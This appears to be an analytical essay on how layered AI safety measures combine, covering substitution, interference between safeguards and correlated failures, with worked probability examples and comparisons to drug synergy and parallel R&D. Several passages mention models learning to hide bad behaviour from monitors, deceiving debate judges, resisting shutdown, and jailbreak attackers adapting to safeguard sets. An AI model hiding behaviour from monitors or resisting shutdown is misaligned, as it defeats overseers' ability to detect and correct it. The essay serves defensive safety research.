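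When a company hires people to check an AI agent's actions, each new reviewer adds capacity until someone has read every action, and overlap after that. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous actions, and each reviewer has time to read 500 of them and stops 90% of those. The first reviewer stops 450. A second who reads the other 500 also stops 450, so the benefits add and the reviewers are not substitutes. A third has to reread actions that a colleague has already checked and, if their mistakes are independent, stops only 45 more.

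The type a pair of measures belongs to can depend on the unit of counting. For a single dangerous request, two different filters are an example of mission overlap, because only one of them needs to catch it. Over a year, they are closer to portfolio diversification, because catching different requests prevents different harms.

Overlap can also protect against an unreliable partner. The US Marine Corps has about 20 squadrons of attack aircraft, although the Air Force could provide the same air support. Blanken and Lepore attribute this to past occasions when Marines on the ground did not get the support they expected. Similarly, a company that builds products on another developer's model may keep its own filter in case the developer weakens or removes the built-in one.

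### When one defence implies another

Duddu and colleagues, who studied which defences conflict, also describe pairs in which the success of one defence guarantees the protection the other provides, so applying the first may be enough. Their example is group fairness, which limits differences in how a model treats groups such as men and women, and attribute privacy, which stops outsiders from working out a person's race or sex from the model's outputs.

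The example comes from Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*. Suppose a bank's model approves loans for 60% of men and 40% of women. An attacker who guesses "man" after every approval and "woman" after every refusal is right about 60% of the men and 60% of the women. Aalmoes and colleagues proved that the best possible accuracy for an attacker who sees only the decision, averaged over the two groups, is

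½ × (1 + gap)

where the gap is the difference between the approval rates, here 0.2. The proof is short because a yes-or-no decision allows only four ways of guessing: always "man", always "woman", follow the decision, or reverse it. A fairness rule called demographic parity makes the approval rates equal. The gap becomes zero, and the attacker does no better than a coin toss.

Aalmoes and colleagues tested a similar attack on models that give numerical scores. Averaged over the two groups, the attackers identified a person's sex with 68% accuracy from a model trained on census records and 79% from one trained on face photographs. Training the models for fairness brought both figures close to 50%, but also made the models worse at their tasks. A separate defence against this attack would then add almost no protection.

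The guarantee depends on the definition of fairness. Another common rule, equalised odds, requires the model to approve the same share of people who would repay in both groups, and the same share of those who would not. Suppose 70% of men and 50% of women would repay a loan, and the model approves 80% of those who would and 10% of those who would not. It satisfies the rule but approves 59% of men and 45% of women, so the attacker is right 57% of the time. Aalmoes and colleagues proved that equalised odds reduces the attacker to chance only if the groups have the same repayment rate or the model's decisions are unrelated to repayment.

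Fairness replaces only this one privacy defence. Aalmoes and colleagues cite earlier research which found that fairness training can make it easier to discover whether someone's record was in the training data, and that fairness can conflict with differential privacy. Attribute privacy also doesn't guarantee fair treatment. A bank could hide applicants' sex by adding noise to the scores that outsiders see, but still base its loans on the original scores, which would leave women less likely to get a loan.

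### Debate, amplification and robustness

Lines of research can be substitutes too. In a comment on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a forum post from 2020, a reader argued that people can neglect one area of AI safety if another can take its place. The reader gave the example of substituting debate (AI systems arguing before a human judge) for amplification (a person dividing a task among AI systems). The reader considered alignment and robustness (reliable behaviour in unusual or hostile conditions) to be complements, so researchers would probably have to solve both. The comment refers to *When causes multiply*, which argues for funding only the best cause if the effects of causes add, but spreading resources across causes if they multiply.

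The economists' test supports the distinction between the two kinds of pair. Suppose researchers have an independent 50% chance of solving each of two problems, and extra funding would raise either chance to 60%.

| What safety requires | No extra funding | Extra funding for one | Extra funding for both | Sum of the separate gains | Gain from funding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both solutions | 25% | 30% | 36% | 10 points | 11 points |
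| Either solution | 75% | 80% | 84% | 10 points | 9 points |

Two safety programmes are complements when safety requires both to succeed, and substitutes when either success is enough. Alignment and robustness are complements if a failure of either could cause an irreversible catastrophe. If the harms are smaller and recoverable, the benefits may add, because better alignment would prevent harms from wrong goals and better robustness would prevent harms from strange inputs, whether or not anyone had solved the other problem.

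*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) provides part of the case for treating debate and amplification as substitutes. Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification. In idealised form, both methods can solve problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They also rely on similar assumptions about people. Debate assumes that lying to a human judge is harder than refuting the lie, and basic amplification assumes that lying is harder than exposing the lie through questions that a human would ask.

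But the two methods have different strengths. Debaters learn by competing to find flaws in each other's claims, whereas in basic amplification the system learns from questions that people wrote. Debate can therefore work even when no person would think of the right question. If a judge can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate about the best of 1,000 needs only two steps: one debater names a place, and the other names a better one if it exists. Amplification would need about ten levels of comparison. Debate loses this advantage if the questioner in amplification also learns by competition.

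Dung and Mai treat debate and amplification as different methods because in amplification a person directly divides up the task. They also describe a weakness particular to debate, which may fail if it is no easier to persuade people of truths than of falsehoods. According to Irving and colleagues, however, basic amplification has a similar weakness, because it too assumes that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

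The forum argument depends partly on how far the two methods share weaknesses. If people turn out to be poor judges and both methods depend on good judgement, both will fail, and research on the second will have provided little protection. But one may work where the other fails if their weaknesses differ, so neglecting either would be a mistake. Either way, the claim that debate can replace amplification assumes that debate will work, which nobody knows yet. Research on debate continues, including *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which an Australian government department funded.

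### The value of a second research programme

When two measures are already in use, their records show roughly what each adds to the other. Research programmes have no such record, so funding a second one also lets the funder choose between them after learning more. The value of having that choice, called option value, can make a second programme worthwhile even if only one result will ever be used.

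*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts a 1961 example from the economist Richard Nelson. An air force needs one new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor falls to 36%, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million.

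| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

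Building a second prototype saves money and time, even though the finished aircraft would be perfect substitutes. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three prototypes is best.

Scherer objects that Nelson compared only prototypes built at the same time. The last row of the table gives Scherer's alternative, in which the air force starts another prototype only if the previous one disappoints. This plan is the cheapest but the slowest. By the table's figures, it is the best choice only if a month of delay costs less than about $510,000. In safety research, the harm from delay depends on how soon developers will need the result. Waiting for one programme to fail before starting another is not viable if dangerous systems may arrive before the second could finish.

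Parallel research also helps less when the programmes tend to fail together. If two prototypes always turned out equally good or equally poor, building both would cost $100 million and save no time. In Nelson's example, two prototypes cost more than one if the correlation between their results is above about 0.17, though they still save time on average unless the correlation is perfect. The case for funding both debate and amplification therefore depends on their having different weaknesses.

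*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) found the case for parallel projects clearest when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The American atomic bomb project met at least the first two conditions. It began with five ways of producing the bomb material, and, according to Scherer, the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Alignment research also seeks a large advance by uncertain means, but its prototypes are cheap only if small experiments can show what would happen in much more capable models.

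The case for a second programme may be stronger in safety research than in Nelson's example, because developers might use a second successful safety method as another layer, while the air force has no use for a second successful fighter design. Developers can add that layer only if the methods are compatible. Dung and Mai point out that debate and amplification rely on a model acquiring its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas developers usually apply RLHF (training on people's ratings) to a model that already has most of its abilities.

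A method that does not fit into the current training process can still be useful as a reserve. Dung and Mai give the example of training methods meant to produce AI systems that do not resist shutdown. It is not yet clear whether current methods will lead to such resistance. If they do, developers who already have an alternative could switch to it, while those who neglected it because it was a substitute for current methods would have to start the research when they already needed the result.

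## Measuring which of the three is present

To find out why two safety measures prevent less harm than expected, a tester can run the same dangerous cases under four conditions: with neither measure, with A alone, with B alone and with both. In every run, the tester records each measure's verdict on every case, even after another measure has stopped it. Suppose the runs give these results:

| Condition | A misses | B misses | Cases that end in harm |
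|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | – | 1,000 |
| A alone | 100 | – | 100 |
| B alone | – | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 300 | 100 | 50 |

Together, A and B miss 50 cases, 40 more (4 percentage points) than the 10 expected if they missed cases independently at their original rates. A's miss rate triples when B is present, which is anti-complementarity. But if the misses were independent at the new rates, the pair would miss only 30 cases, so something else accounts for the other 20.

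### Running the test

To record every verdict, testers have to let a case continue after a measure would have stopped it. They do this in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where no real harm can follow. Each measure should get the input it would get in real use. If B rewrites text before A reads it, A should get the rewritten text in the combined run and the original text when it runs alone. Giving A the original both times would hide the interference the test is meant to find.

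The result to record for safety training is whether the model refuses, so the tester has to send the model even the requests that a filter has blocked. If one measure might weaken another by changing people's behaviour, those people must know during the test whether it is present. For example, guards who relax when they have colleagues will not relax in a test that hides the colleagues from them.

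The run with neither measure is necessary because some dangerous cases come to nothing anyway. Demidenko and Miller (2019), in *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence*, make the same correction for cells that would have died without any drug. Applied to harm rates, their condition for independence is:

harm with A × harm with B = harm with neither × harm with both

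Suppose 500 of 1,000 cases end in harm when neither measure is used, and 100 do when either one is used alone. Each measure then leaves a fifth of the harm, so if the two work independently, using both should leave a fifth of those 100 cases, or 20. A tester who instead multiplied the two raw harm rates of 10% would expect only 10 cases, and would wrongly conclude from the other 10 that the measures work less well together than independent ones would.

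*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives a more extreme example. It tests seven safeguards for a language model on the same 800 prompts and records which prompts led to a harmful answer under each. For two of the safeguards, a filter for improbable text and a detector that reads the model's internal activity, the results had a correlation of 1.000. Neither had blocked a single prompt, so the correlation reflected the model's own harmful answers and refusals rather than a shared blind spot. Both safeguards also had a correlation of 1.000 with the run that used no safeguard. Comparing the safeguards' own verdicts would have made this clear immediately. Two measures that miss everything have a covariance of zero, because neither one's misses vary.

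Testers should also repeat at least one condition unchanged, to see how much results vary by chance. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran prompts with the model's deliberate randomness switched off, 6.3% of the responses still changed. The grading model changed its label in 4.7% of repeated judgements of the same text. A rise of one or two percentage points in a measure's miss rate may therefore be noise.

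### What a log of first catches leaves out

Deployed systems usually stop checking a case once one measure has stopped it. If A ran first in the example, the log would record that A stopped 700 cases, B stopped 250 of the remaining 300, and 50 got through. It would not record which of those 700 cases B would also have stopped.

The log is the same whether B would have missed 50 of those 700 or about 117. If 50, B's overall miss rate is 10%, and the pair shares 20 more misses than chance would produce. If about 117, B's overall miss rate is 16.7% and the misses are independent, so the whole shortfall comes from higher miss rates.

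An operator can fill the gap by sampling. Suppose the operator runs B on a random 70 of the 700 cases that A stopped, and B misses 5. That suggests B would miss about 50 of the 700, but with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 110.

Reviewing only the cases where two measures disagree leaves a different gap. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports on two AI classifiers that judged the same 82,332 cases. One was wrong on 19.3% of the cases and the other on 19.7%. Both were wrong on 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent. Of the combined system's 17,000 errors, 57.2% occurred where the classifiers agreed, so a team that checked only disagreements would have missed them.

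Separate studies of each measure cannot supply the missing information either. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026) estimates the percentage of patients with a condition that at least one of two ultrasound markers would detect. The estimate is 58.2% if the markers are assumed to err independently, but 40.7% after allowing for their shared errors.

### Splitting the shortfall

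Complete records allow a tester to divide the shortfall between anti-complementarity and correlated failure. The split below is a derivation made here, not a published formula, and it needs only the definition of covariance. As before, a and b are the miss rates alone, a′ and b′ the miss rates with both measures present, and J the joint miss rate, so that J = a′b′ + covariance. Subtracting the independence baseline, ab, from both sides gives:

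J − ab = (a′b′ − ab) + covariance

The term in brackets is the change in the product of the miss rates, which measures anti-complementarity. The covariance measures correlated failure. In the example, J is 5% and the baseline is 1%, so the shortfall is 4 points. The product of the miss rates rises from 1% to 30% × 10% = 3%, which accounts for 2 of those points. The covariance is 5% − 3% = 2%, which accounts for the other 2.

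If both miss rates change, the bracketed term can be split into three parts. Suppose A's miss rate rises from 10% to 30% and B's from 10% to 20%, so that their product rises by 5 percentage points. A's change alone would add 2 points, and B's alone would add 1. The remaining 2 points arise only because both rates changed, and there is no uniquely correct way to assign them to either measure.

The same four runs show substitution. B alone prevents 900 harms, but adding it to A prevents only 50 more, reducing harm from 100 cases to 50. B's marginal contribution is therefore 850 less than its effect alone. Of that difference, 810 is the duplication expected even if measures with these solo miss rates were independent. The other 40 is the shortfall, 20 from each cause. Measuring only the marginal contribution requires the harm totals but not the verdicts.

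A positive covariance does not show when the overlap arose, but the solo runs can, because they used the same cases. If A and B each missed the same 30 cases when run alone, the 20 shared misses beyond the 10 expected by chance existed before the measures were combined. If they shared only 10 misses when run alone, the extra overlap appeared when the measures ran together, perhaps because B disguises the cases it fails to stop. Both count as correlated failure, but changing how the measures connect might remove it only in the second situation.

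Effects in opposite directions can also cancel. Alotaibi and Ahmed found this when they counted how many of 100 harmless prompts their seven safeguards wrongly refused:

| How they obtained the figure | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Calculated as if the safeguards refused independently | 81 |
| Counted from the separate runs of each safeguard | 60 |
| Measured with all seven running together | 83 |

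The safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts, which lowered the count from 81 to 60. Running them together then raised it to 83, because the full set refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to two safeguards that alter how the model generates its answer and so change what other safeguards examine. A tester who compared only 83 with 81 would have concluded that the safeguards were independent and did not affect one another.

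The tester can check the covariance by shuffling each measure's verdicts from the combined run separately across the cases, counting the joint misses, and repeating this many times. Shuffling preserves each measure's miss rate but removes any correlation between the measures' misses, so the counts show how many joint misses chance alone would produce.

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) applies this check to false alarms from six language-model reviewers who decide by majority. When the reviewers worked alone, the panel's false-alarm rate was 13 points higher than their individual error rates predicted, because they tended to err on the same items. When they saw a wrong message, the panel's rate matched the prediction from their now higher error rates, which points to worse individual judgement instead of extra overlap. However, the reviewers were then wrong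 almost every time, so their errors could hardly have coincided more often than chance predicts, and the check could not have found much extra overlap.

### Bliss, Loewe and the sham experiment

Pharmacologists have argued about baselines for about a century. They call a combined effect above the baseline synergy and one below it antagonism, and they mainly use two baselines. Bliss independence is the independence baseline again, with the shares of cells that survive each drug in place of miss rates. Loewe additivity instead treats the drugs as interchangeable doses. Let X₁ and X₂ be the doses at which each drug alone achieves a certain effect. Smaller doses x₁ and x₂ should achieve the same effect together when:

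x₁/X₁ + x₂/X₂ = 1

If 10 mg of one drug kills half the cells, and 20 mg of another does too, then 5 mg of the first with 10 mg of the second should also kill half.

The sham experiment, in which a researcher unknowingly combines a drug with itself, shows how the two baselines can disagree. Suppose 1 mg kills 50% of the cells and 2 mg kills only 60%, because many of the remaining cells are resistant. The researcher adds 1 mg to 1 mg and sees 60% killed. Bliss independence predicts 75%, so the result looks like antagonism, although there is only one drug. Loewe additivity correctly predicts 60%. The error can also go the other way. If 1 mg kills 10% and 2 mg kills 50%, Bliss independence predicts 19%, and the drug appears to have synergy with itself. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, report that Loewe's prediction is usually higher than Bliss's when the effect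 rises steeply with the dose, and lower when it rises slowly.

Running the same filter twice is a sham experiment for safety measures. If a filter misses 100 of 1,000 cases and always gives the same verdict on the same case, the second pass will miss the same 100. The independence baseline is only 10 cases missed by both passes, so a comparison of totals alone would suggest that the passes interfere with each other. The four-condition test correctly identifies the problem as overlap, because each pass's miss rate stays at 10% and covariance accounts for the whole 9-point shortfall.

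Some pharmacologists have used the sham experiment to argue that Loewe's baseline is better in general. Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024), in *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, reply that Bliss's baseline was meant for drugs that act on different targets, and Loewe's for drugs that act on the same one. Tang and colleagues are less willing to choose a baseline by mechanism, because researchers often know too little about how drugs work. They also observe that researchers tend to favour whichever baseline predicts the smaller effect, since that makes synergy easier to claim.

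At a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, researchers from both camps agreed that anyone who reports synergy or antagonism should name the baseline, as in "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe antagonism". Safety researchers could do the same, though they will seldom be able to use Loewe's baseline, because a filter or a legal rule usually has nothing equivalent to a dose.

Another solution is to build overlap into the baseline. *Modeling combination therapies in patient cohorts and cell cultures* (Arun, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does this with a correlation between the doses of each drug that would kill a given cell. At a correlation of 0, the model gives Bliss's prediction, and at 1 it gives the correct answer for a drug combined with itself. The model adequately described 22 of the 26 drug combinations tested on breast cancer cells, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.21. But each correlation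 was fitted to the combination's own results, so a steady interaction between two drugs could be mistaken for correlation. Distinguishing them requires measuring the overlap independently.

### Separate measurements of R-CHOP

*A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing* (Palmer, Chidley and Sorger, 2019) did this for R-CHOP, a five-drug mixture that often cures a common lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system). It tested whether the mixture works because the drugs strengthen one another or because few cancer cells can resist several of them.

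To measure interaction, they grew lymphoma cells and treated them with all ten pairs of the drugs, testing every combination of 11 doses of each drug. They also tested all 26 mixtures of two to five drugs on three cell lines. No pair showed synergy under either baseline. Most pairs were close to additive, but cyclophosphamide and doxorubicin each strongly weakened vincristine. A likely reason is that vincristine kills dividing cells, while the DNA damage from the other two drugs stops cells from dividing. For all five drugs together, the sum in Loewe's equation was 0.80, 1.1 and 1.7 in the three cell lines, where 1 means no interaction and higher values mean antagonism.

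To measure overlap, the researchers took about a million mutated cell clones and gave each a DNA barcode. They divided the clones among separate cultures and treated each culture with only one drug, in three replicates. A clone counted as resistant if it became at least ten times as common. The results for the four drugs that killed these cells on their own were:

| Drugs resisted | Number of clones |
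|---|---|
| A particular drug | 2,000 to 13,000 |
| A particular pair | 30 to 300 |
| A particular set of three | 1 to 10 |
| All four | 0 |

They expressed the overlap on a scale where 0 is the amount chance would produce and 1 is the most that the separate resistance rates allow:

(observed overlap − chance overlap) / (maximum overlap − chance overlap)

The average score was 0.016. As a check, two sets of experiments with vincristine alone, at different doses, were compared with each other. They scored 0.69, where perfect replicates would score 1. The method therefore misses some real overlap, but not nearly enough to explain a score of 0.016. A second method, which turned individual genes down or up, gave a higher average of 0.05, mainly because some genes protect cells against several drugs. The same scale works for safety measures. In the worked example, the score is (5 − 3) / (10 −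 3), or 0.29.

A clone that survives the whole mixture might resist one drug strongly or several mildly. Testing the drugs one at a time distinguishes these possibilities, which treating the clones with the mixture alone would not have done. A complete set of verdicts does the same for safety measures.

R-CHOP shows that a combination can be very effective even when some of its parts interfere with each other, as long as few cells can resist several of them. However, the experiments used cultured cells and left out much of the immune system's role. One of the five drugs, prednisone, did not kill the cultured cells, although it does kill lymphoma cells in patients. Palmer and colleagues also measured interaction over three days but resistance over repeated treatments, so their two results can't be added to give a single shortfall, as the two terms of the split can.

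### How many cases a test needs

Joint misses can occur even if a test finds none. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Independent trials with no joint miss | Joint miss rate could still be as high as |
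|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If two layers each miss 1% of cases and their misses are independent, both will miss the same case about 1 time in 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a joint miss to show that the pair does no worse than that. The trials must also be independent, because 30,000 rewordings of the same 100 requests provide much less evidence than 30,000 different requests.

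Detecting a shortfall takes fewer cases when the measures are weak. In a test of 1,000 cases, the 2-point covariance in the worked example is between four and five times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With 100 cases it is only about one and a half times the standard error, too little to rule out chance. Demidenko and Miller found the same problem in tests that exposed water fleas to nickel and copper, with three or four repetitions of each treatment. The results suggested that 17% more fleas would have survived if the metals had acted independently, but chance produces differences of that size too often for the result to count as evidence of synergy.

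A developer who misjudges how correlated its tests are can badly underestimate how many it needs. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) models a developer who releases an AI model only if it passes every test in a set. In one configuration, eight tests are enough for a chosen level of trust if their errors are independent. With an underlying correlation of 0.5, the developer needs 5,182 tests and rejects more than nine out of ten good models. The calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that all tests have the same error rates and every pair is equally correlated, so these figures illustrate the danger but do not predict the results for a real set of tests.

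The number of combinations is a further obstacle. Ten measures can be combined in 1,024 ways, counting the arrangement with no measures, so testing every combination at 30,000 trials each would take about 31 million trials. Applying the four-condition test to all 45 pairs would take far fewer trials, because the pairs can share the ten solo runs and the run with no measures, for a total of 56 arrangements. However, it would miss any effect that appears only when three or more measures run together.

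*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) suggests fractional designs, which test a selected portion of the combinations. A standard design of this type can estimate the effects of ten measures and all 45 pairwise interactions from 128 combinations, if interactions among three or more measures are negligible. The paper also mentions Plackett–Burman designs, which need fewer combinations but are a poor choice for finding interference, because they mix the effect of each measure with the interactions between other measures.

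Testers can also discard some combinations in advance. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, started with 15 defences and tested against attacks only the four combinations in each group that did least damage to the model's ordinary answers. This is a sensible way to find a usable set of defences, but it doesn't show whether the defences in the discarded combinations interfere or overlap. Testers could instead use a procedure such as DEF\Con to select the pairs most likely to conflict, although they should not skip a pair just because the procedure labels it "compatible".

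Finally, an adaptive adversary changes the cases being tested. Someone who faces A alone will look for requests that A misses, and someone who faces both measures will look for different ones, so the runs no longer compare the same cases. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, attackers adapted their prompts to each arrangement. Based on the separate results for six safeguards, 47% of harmful requests would be expected to succeed against all of them, but 57% succeeded against the assembled set. That gap might come from interference between the safeguards, the attackers' adaptation, or both. A test on fixed cases can show how two measures combine on those cases, but estimating the harm from a determined attacker requires attacks on the complete arrangement.

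## How defence-in-depth arguments confuse the three

The usual argument for adding another layer rests on four premises, though people rarely state all four. The table lists them for adding B to A. As before, a and b are the miss rates of A and B alone, a′ and b′ are their miss rates in combination, and J is the joint miss rate.

| Premise | In symbols | What makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged miss rates: neither layer misses more cases in combination than alone | a′ ≤ a and b′ ≤ b | Anti-complementarity |
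| Independent misses: the layers miss the same case no more often than chance would produce | J ≤ a′b′ | Correlated failure |
| Sufficiency: one working layer prevents the harm | Harm follows only if both miss | An arrangement in which every measure has to work |
| Value: the new layer prevents enough further harm to justify its cost | (a − J) × harm at stake > cost of B | Substitution, if it leaves B too little to do |

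Substitution follows from the other three premises, so it threatens only the value premise. When A and B are independent, B prevents only 90 further harms, even though everything has worked as the argument assumes. The only remaining question is whether preventing those 90 harms justifies adding B.

Anti-complementarity and correlated failure can also make a layer poor value, so they are easy to mistake for substitution. At the earlier price of $10,000 for each of those 90 harms, a company willing to pay $15,000 per harm prevented should buy B. If 60 cases get past the pair instead of 10, B prevents only 40 further harms, at $22,500 each, and the company should not buy it. The cost per harm prevented is the same whether B damaged A or the two missed the same cases.

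### Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten

Dung and Mai compare their ten techniques, which have a one-in-ten-billion chance of all failing together, with a single technique that fails with probability 1%. They state two of the premises behind the first figure, that the failures are independent and that each technique is "meant to be sufficient to ensure safety". The only threat to the figure they then discuss is correlation. They do not say that the figure also requires each technique to keep its 10% failure rate when developers use it with the other nine.

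The result is very sensitive to that assumption, even if the failures stay independent:

| Each technique's failure rate in combination | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 20% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 30% | about 1 in 170,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 1,000 |

Even so, Dung and Mai have some reason to concentrate on correlation. The ten techniques would be no better than the single one if each failure rate rose to about 63%, or if a common cause had only a 1% chance of defeating all ten at once. But with only two measures, a large rise in one miss rate can do as much damage as a large overlap in what they miss.

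Dung and Mai raise compatibility mainly as a question of whether techniques fit into the same training process. Their table of failure conditions shows that debate and representation engineering have different weaknesses, and they favour combining the two "if these techniques are compatible". Compatibility needs separate evidence, because one technique can weaken another even when their failures are independent. If each technique misses 10% of dangerous cases and the misses are independent, 1% get past both. If representation engineering raised debate's miss rate to 50% and the misses stayed independent, 5% would get past both.

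Dung and Mai worry that representation engineering may teach a model to deceive more skilfully instead of removing the deception, and they classify this as a failure to generalise safely. But such a model might also be harder for an opponent to expose in a debate, and then representation engineering would have weakened debate. Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system trained with debate, so nobody can measure this effect yet.

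### How developers and surveys use the term

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), uses the term defence in depth for two different arguments. To detect misuse, it recommends combining several methods, including classifiers, probes of a model's internal activity and human reviewers, because they have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes". This is a cautious version of the independence premise, and the plan adds that current research on such combinations has not quantified the benefit. For misaligned models, the term means that monitoring and access control should limit the damage if training fails, which is the sufficiency premise.

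Shah and colleagues also advise developers to be wary of using a monitor as a training signal, because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour from it, which would raise the monitor's miss rate. The plan does not connect this warning with defence in depth.

They also suggest saving money by having a small model check every prompt and pass only uncertain cases to a larger one. This is sensible, but it gives up sufficiency, because the larger model never sees a case that the small one wrongly clears. Suppose each model independently misses 10% of dangerous cases. If both check every prompt and either can block it, together they miss 1%. If the larger model decides only the cases the small one doesn't clear, they miss 19%.

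OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes "safety through redundancy", in which several layers would all need to fail before an incident could occur. Some of these layers consist of training the same model to hold core values, handle conflicting instructions, stay reliable under uncertainty and resist hostile inputs. Because all of this training changes the same weights, later training could overwrite earlier training, and a flaw in the underlying model could defeat all of it. OpenAI also says that it tests components both individually and end to end. An end-to-end test can reveal a shortfall, but not which mechanism caused it.

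In July 2026, OpenAI described rebuilding its safeguards for a long-running model around "defense in depth and trajectory-level monitoring", meaning checks on whole sequences of actions. It also created tests from real incidents and trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions. The company reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is good evidence that the safeguards work as a package, but it does not show whether the layers fail independently.

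Other texts combine the premises within a sentence or two. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends "independent and overlapping layers" so that if one fails, the others "will still be effective". The last phrase could mean that the other layers work as well as before, which is the premise of unchanged miss rates, or that they will catch the case the failed layer missed, which depends on how correlated the layers' failures are.

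*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls for "multiple independent controls", each "covering the failure modes of the others". An independent control that stops 90% of all cases also stops 90% of those another control misses. It would be especially strong against those cases only if the two controls' misses were negatively correlated. Independence also matters only where there are controls to compare, and the survey lists none for seven of its 28 combinations of system layer and attack timescale.

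Imperfect layers can be substitutes in the economists' sense, as A and B are, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls its layers complementary and "not substitutable" because none can stop every attack. The survey also argues that an agent needs protection at most or all stages because a failure at any one can spread to the rest. If so, one working layer is not enough, and multiplying miss rates is the wrong calculation.

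*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, goes further than most and calculates the effect of correlation. It takes each layer's miss rate from earlier literature, which assumes that the rates will hold in the new combination, and then adjusts their product with this formula:

P(correlated) = P(independent)^(1 − ρ) × P(worst layer)^ρ

If "worst layer" means the one that misses most, the formula can give impossible results. Two layers that miss 10% and 50% of cases would together miss 5% if they failed independently. With ρ at 0.8, the formula gives about 32%. Correlated failure alone cannot raise the joint miss rate above the better layer's 10%, so only anti-complementarity could explain that figure.

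### Reasons for caution in one essay

OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, asks why people only ever speak well of the strategy, and gives several reasons for caution. They affect different premises:

| Reason for caution | Premise at risk | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms, cameras and locks may share one power supply | Independent misses | Correlated failure |
| An intelligent adversary can find the weak point of every layer | Independent misses | Correlated failure on the cases the adversary chooses |
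| More components can interfere with one another | Unchanged miss rates | Anti-complementarity |
| Some measures are much more cost-effective than others | Value | Not necessarily any of the three |
| A single researcher may achieve more by working on one layer | Value | Increasing returns to effort |

The essay also warns that complexity makes mistakes in the safety argument itself more likely, which is a reason to doubt every premise. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) warns that excess defences can slow a system down and create a false sense of security. The slowdown affects value, while the false sense of security could raise miss rates if it makes staff less careful.

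In the essay, diminishing returns are a reason to add layers. OscarD points out that a country's thousandth nuclear warhead adds much less deterrence than its tenth, so the money may do more good in another kind of defence. These are diminishing returns within one layer, whereas substitution means that having one layer reduces the benefit of adding another. Suppose another $1 million would either cut layer A's miss rate from 10% to 8% or buy an independent layer B that also misses 10%. Even with A in place, adding B would cut the joint miss rate by 9 percentage points, compared with 2 for improving A.

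The essay lists these separate reasons, then closes by advising that defence in depth is "very reliant on defenses being uncorrelated". This summary omits interference, as does Dung and Mai's arithmetic.

### Why the confusion lasts

Anti-complementarity and correlated failure produce the same symptom, more joint misses than the separate records predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed give an exact formula for two layers, where ρ is the correlation between their misses:

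J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula requires the layers' miss rates on the same inputs. Suppose an analyst instead uses the 10% miss rates that A and B each had alone, and sees 60 joint misses in 1,000 cases. The formula gives a correlation of 0.56, which is correct if the misses overlap. But if B has raised A's miss rate to 60%, the true correlation is zero, and the analyst still gets 0.56 and reports correlated failure.

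The word "redundancy" adds to the confusion because it has three different meanings. Dung and Mai use it for techniques that are each meant to be sufficient. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, uses "redundant layers" for measures that each reduce the chance of catastrophe, which could include measures against different threats. In everyday English, a redundant measure is an unnecessary one, which is closer to extreme substitution.

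Nuclear engineers distinguish some of these ideas. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists three of their principles: redundancy means having backups, diversity means using different designs, and independence means that a common cause cannot defeat several layers at once. Two identical pumps on one power supply are redundant but neither diverse nor independent. None of these definitions covers a backup that damages the original, although engineers could treat that as a failure of independence in a broader sense.

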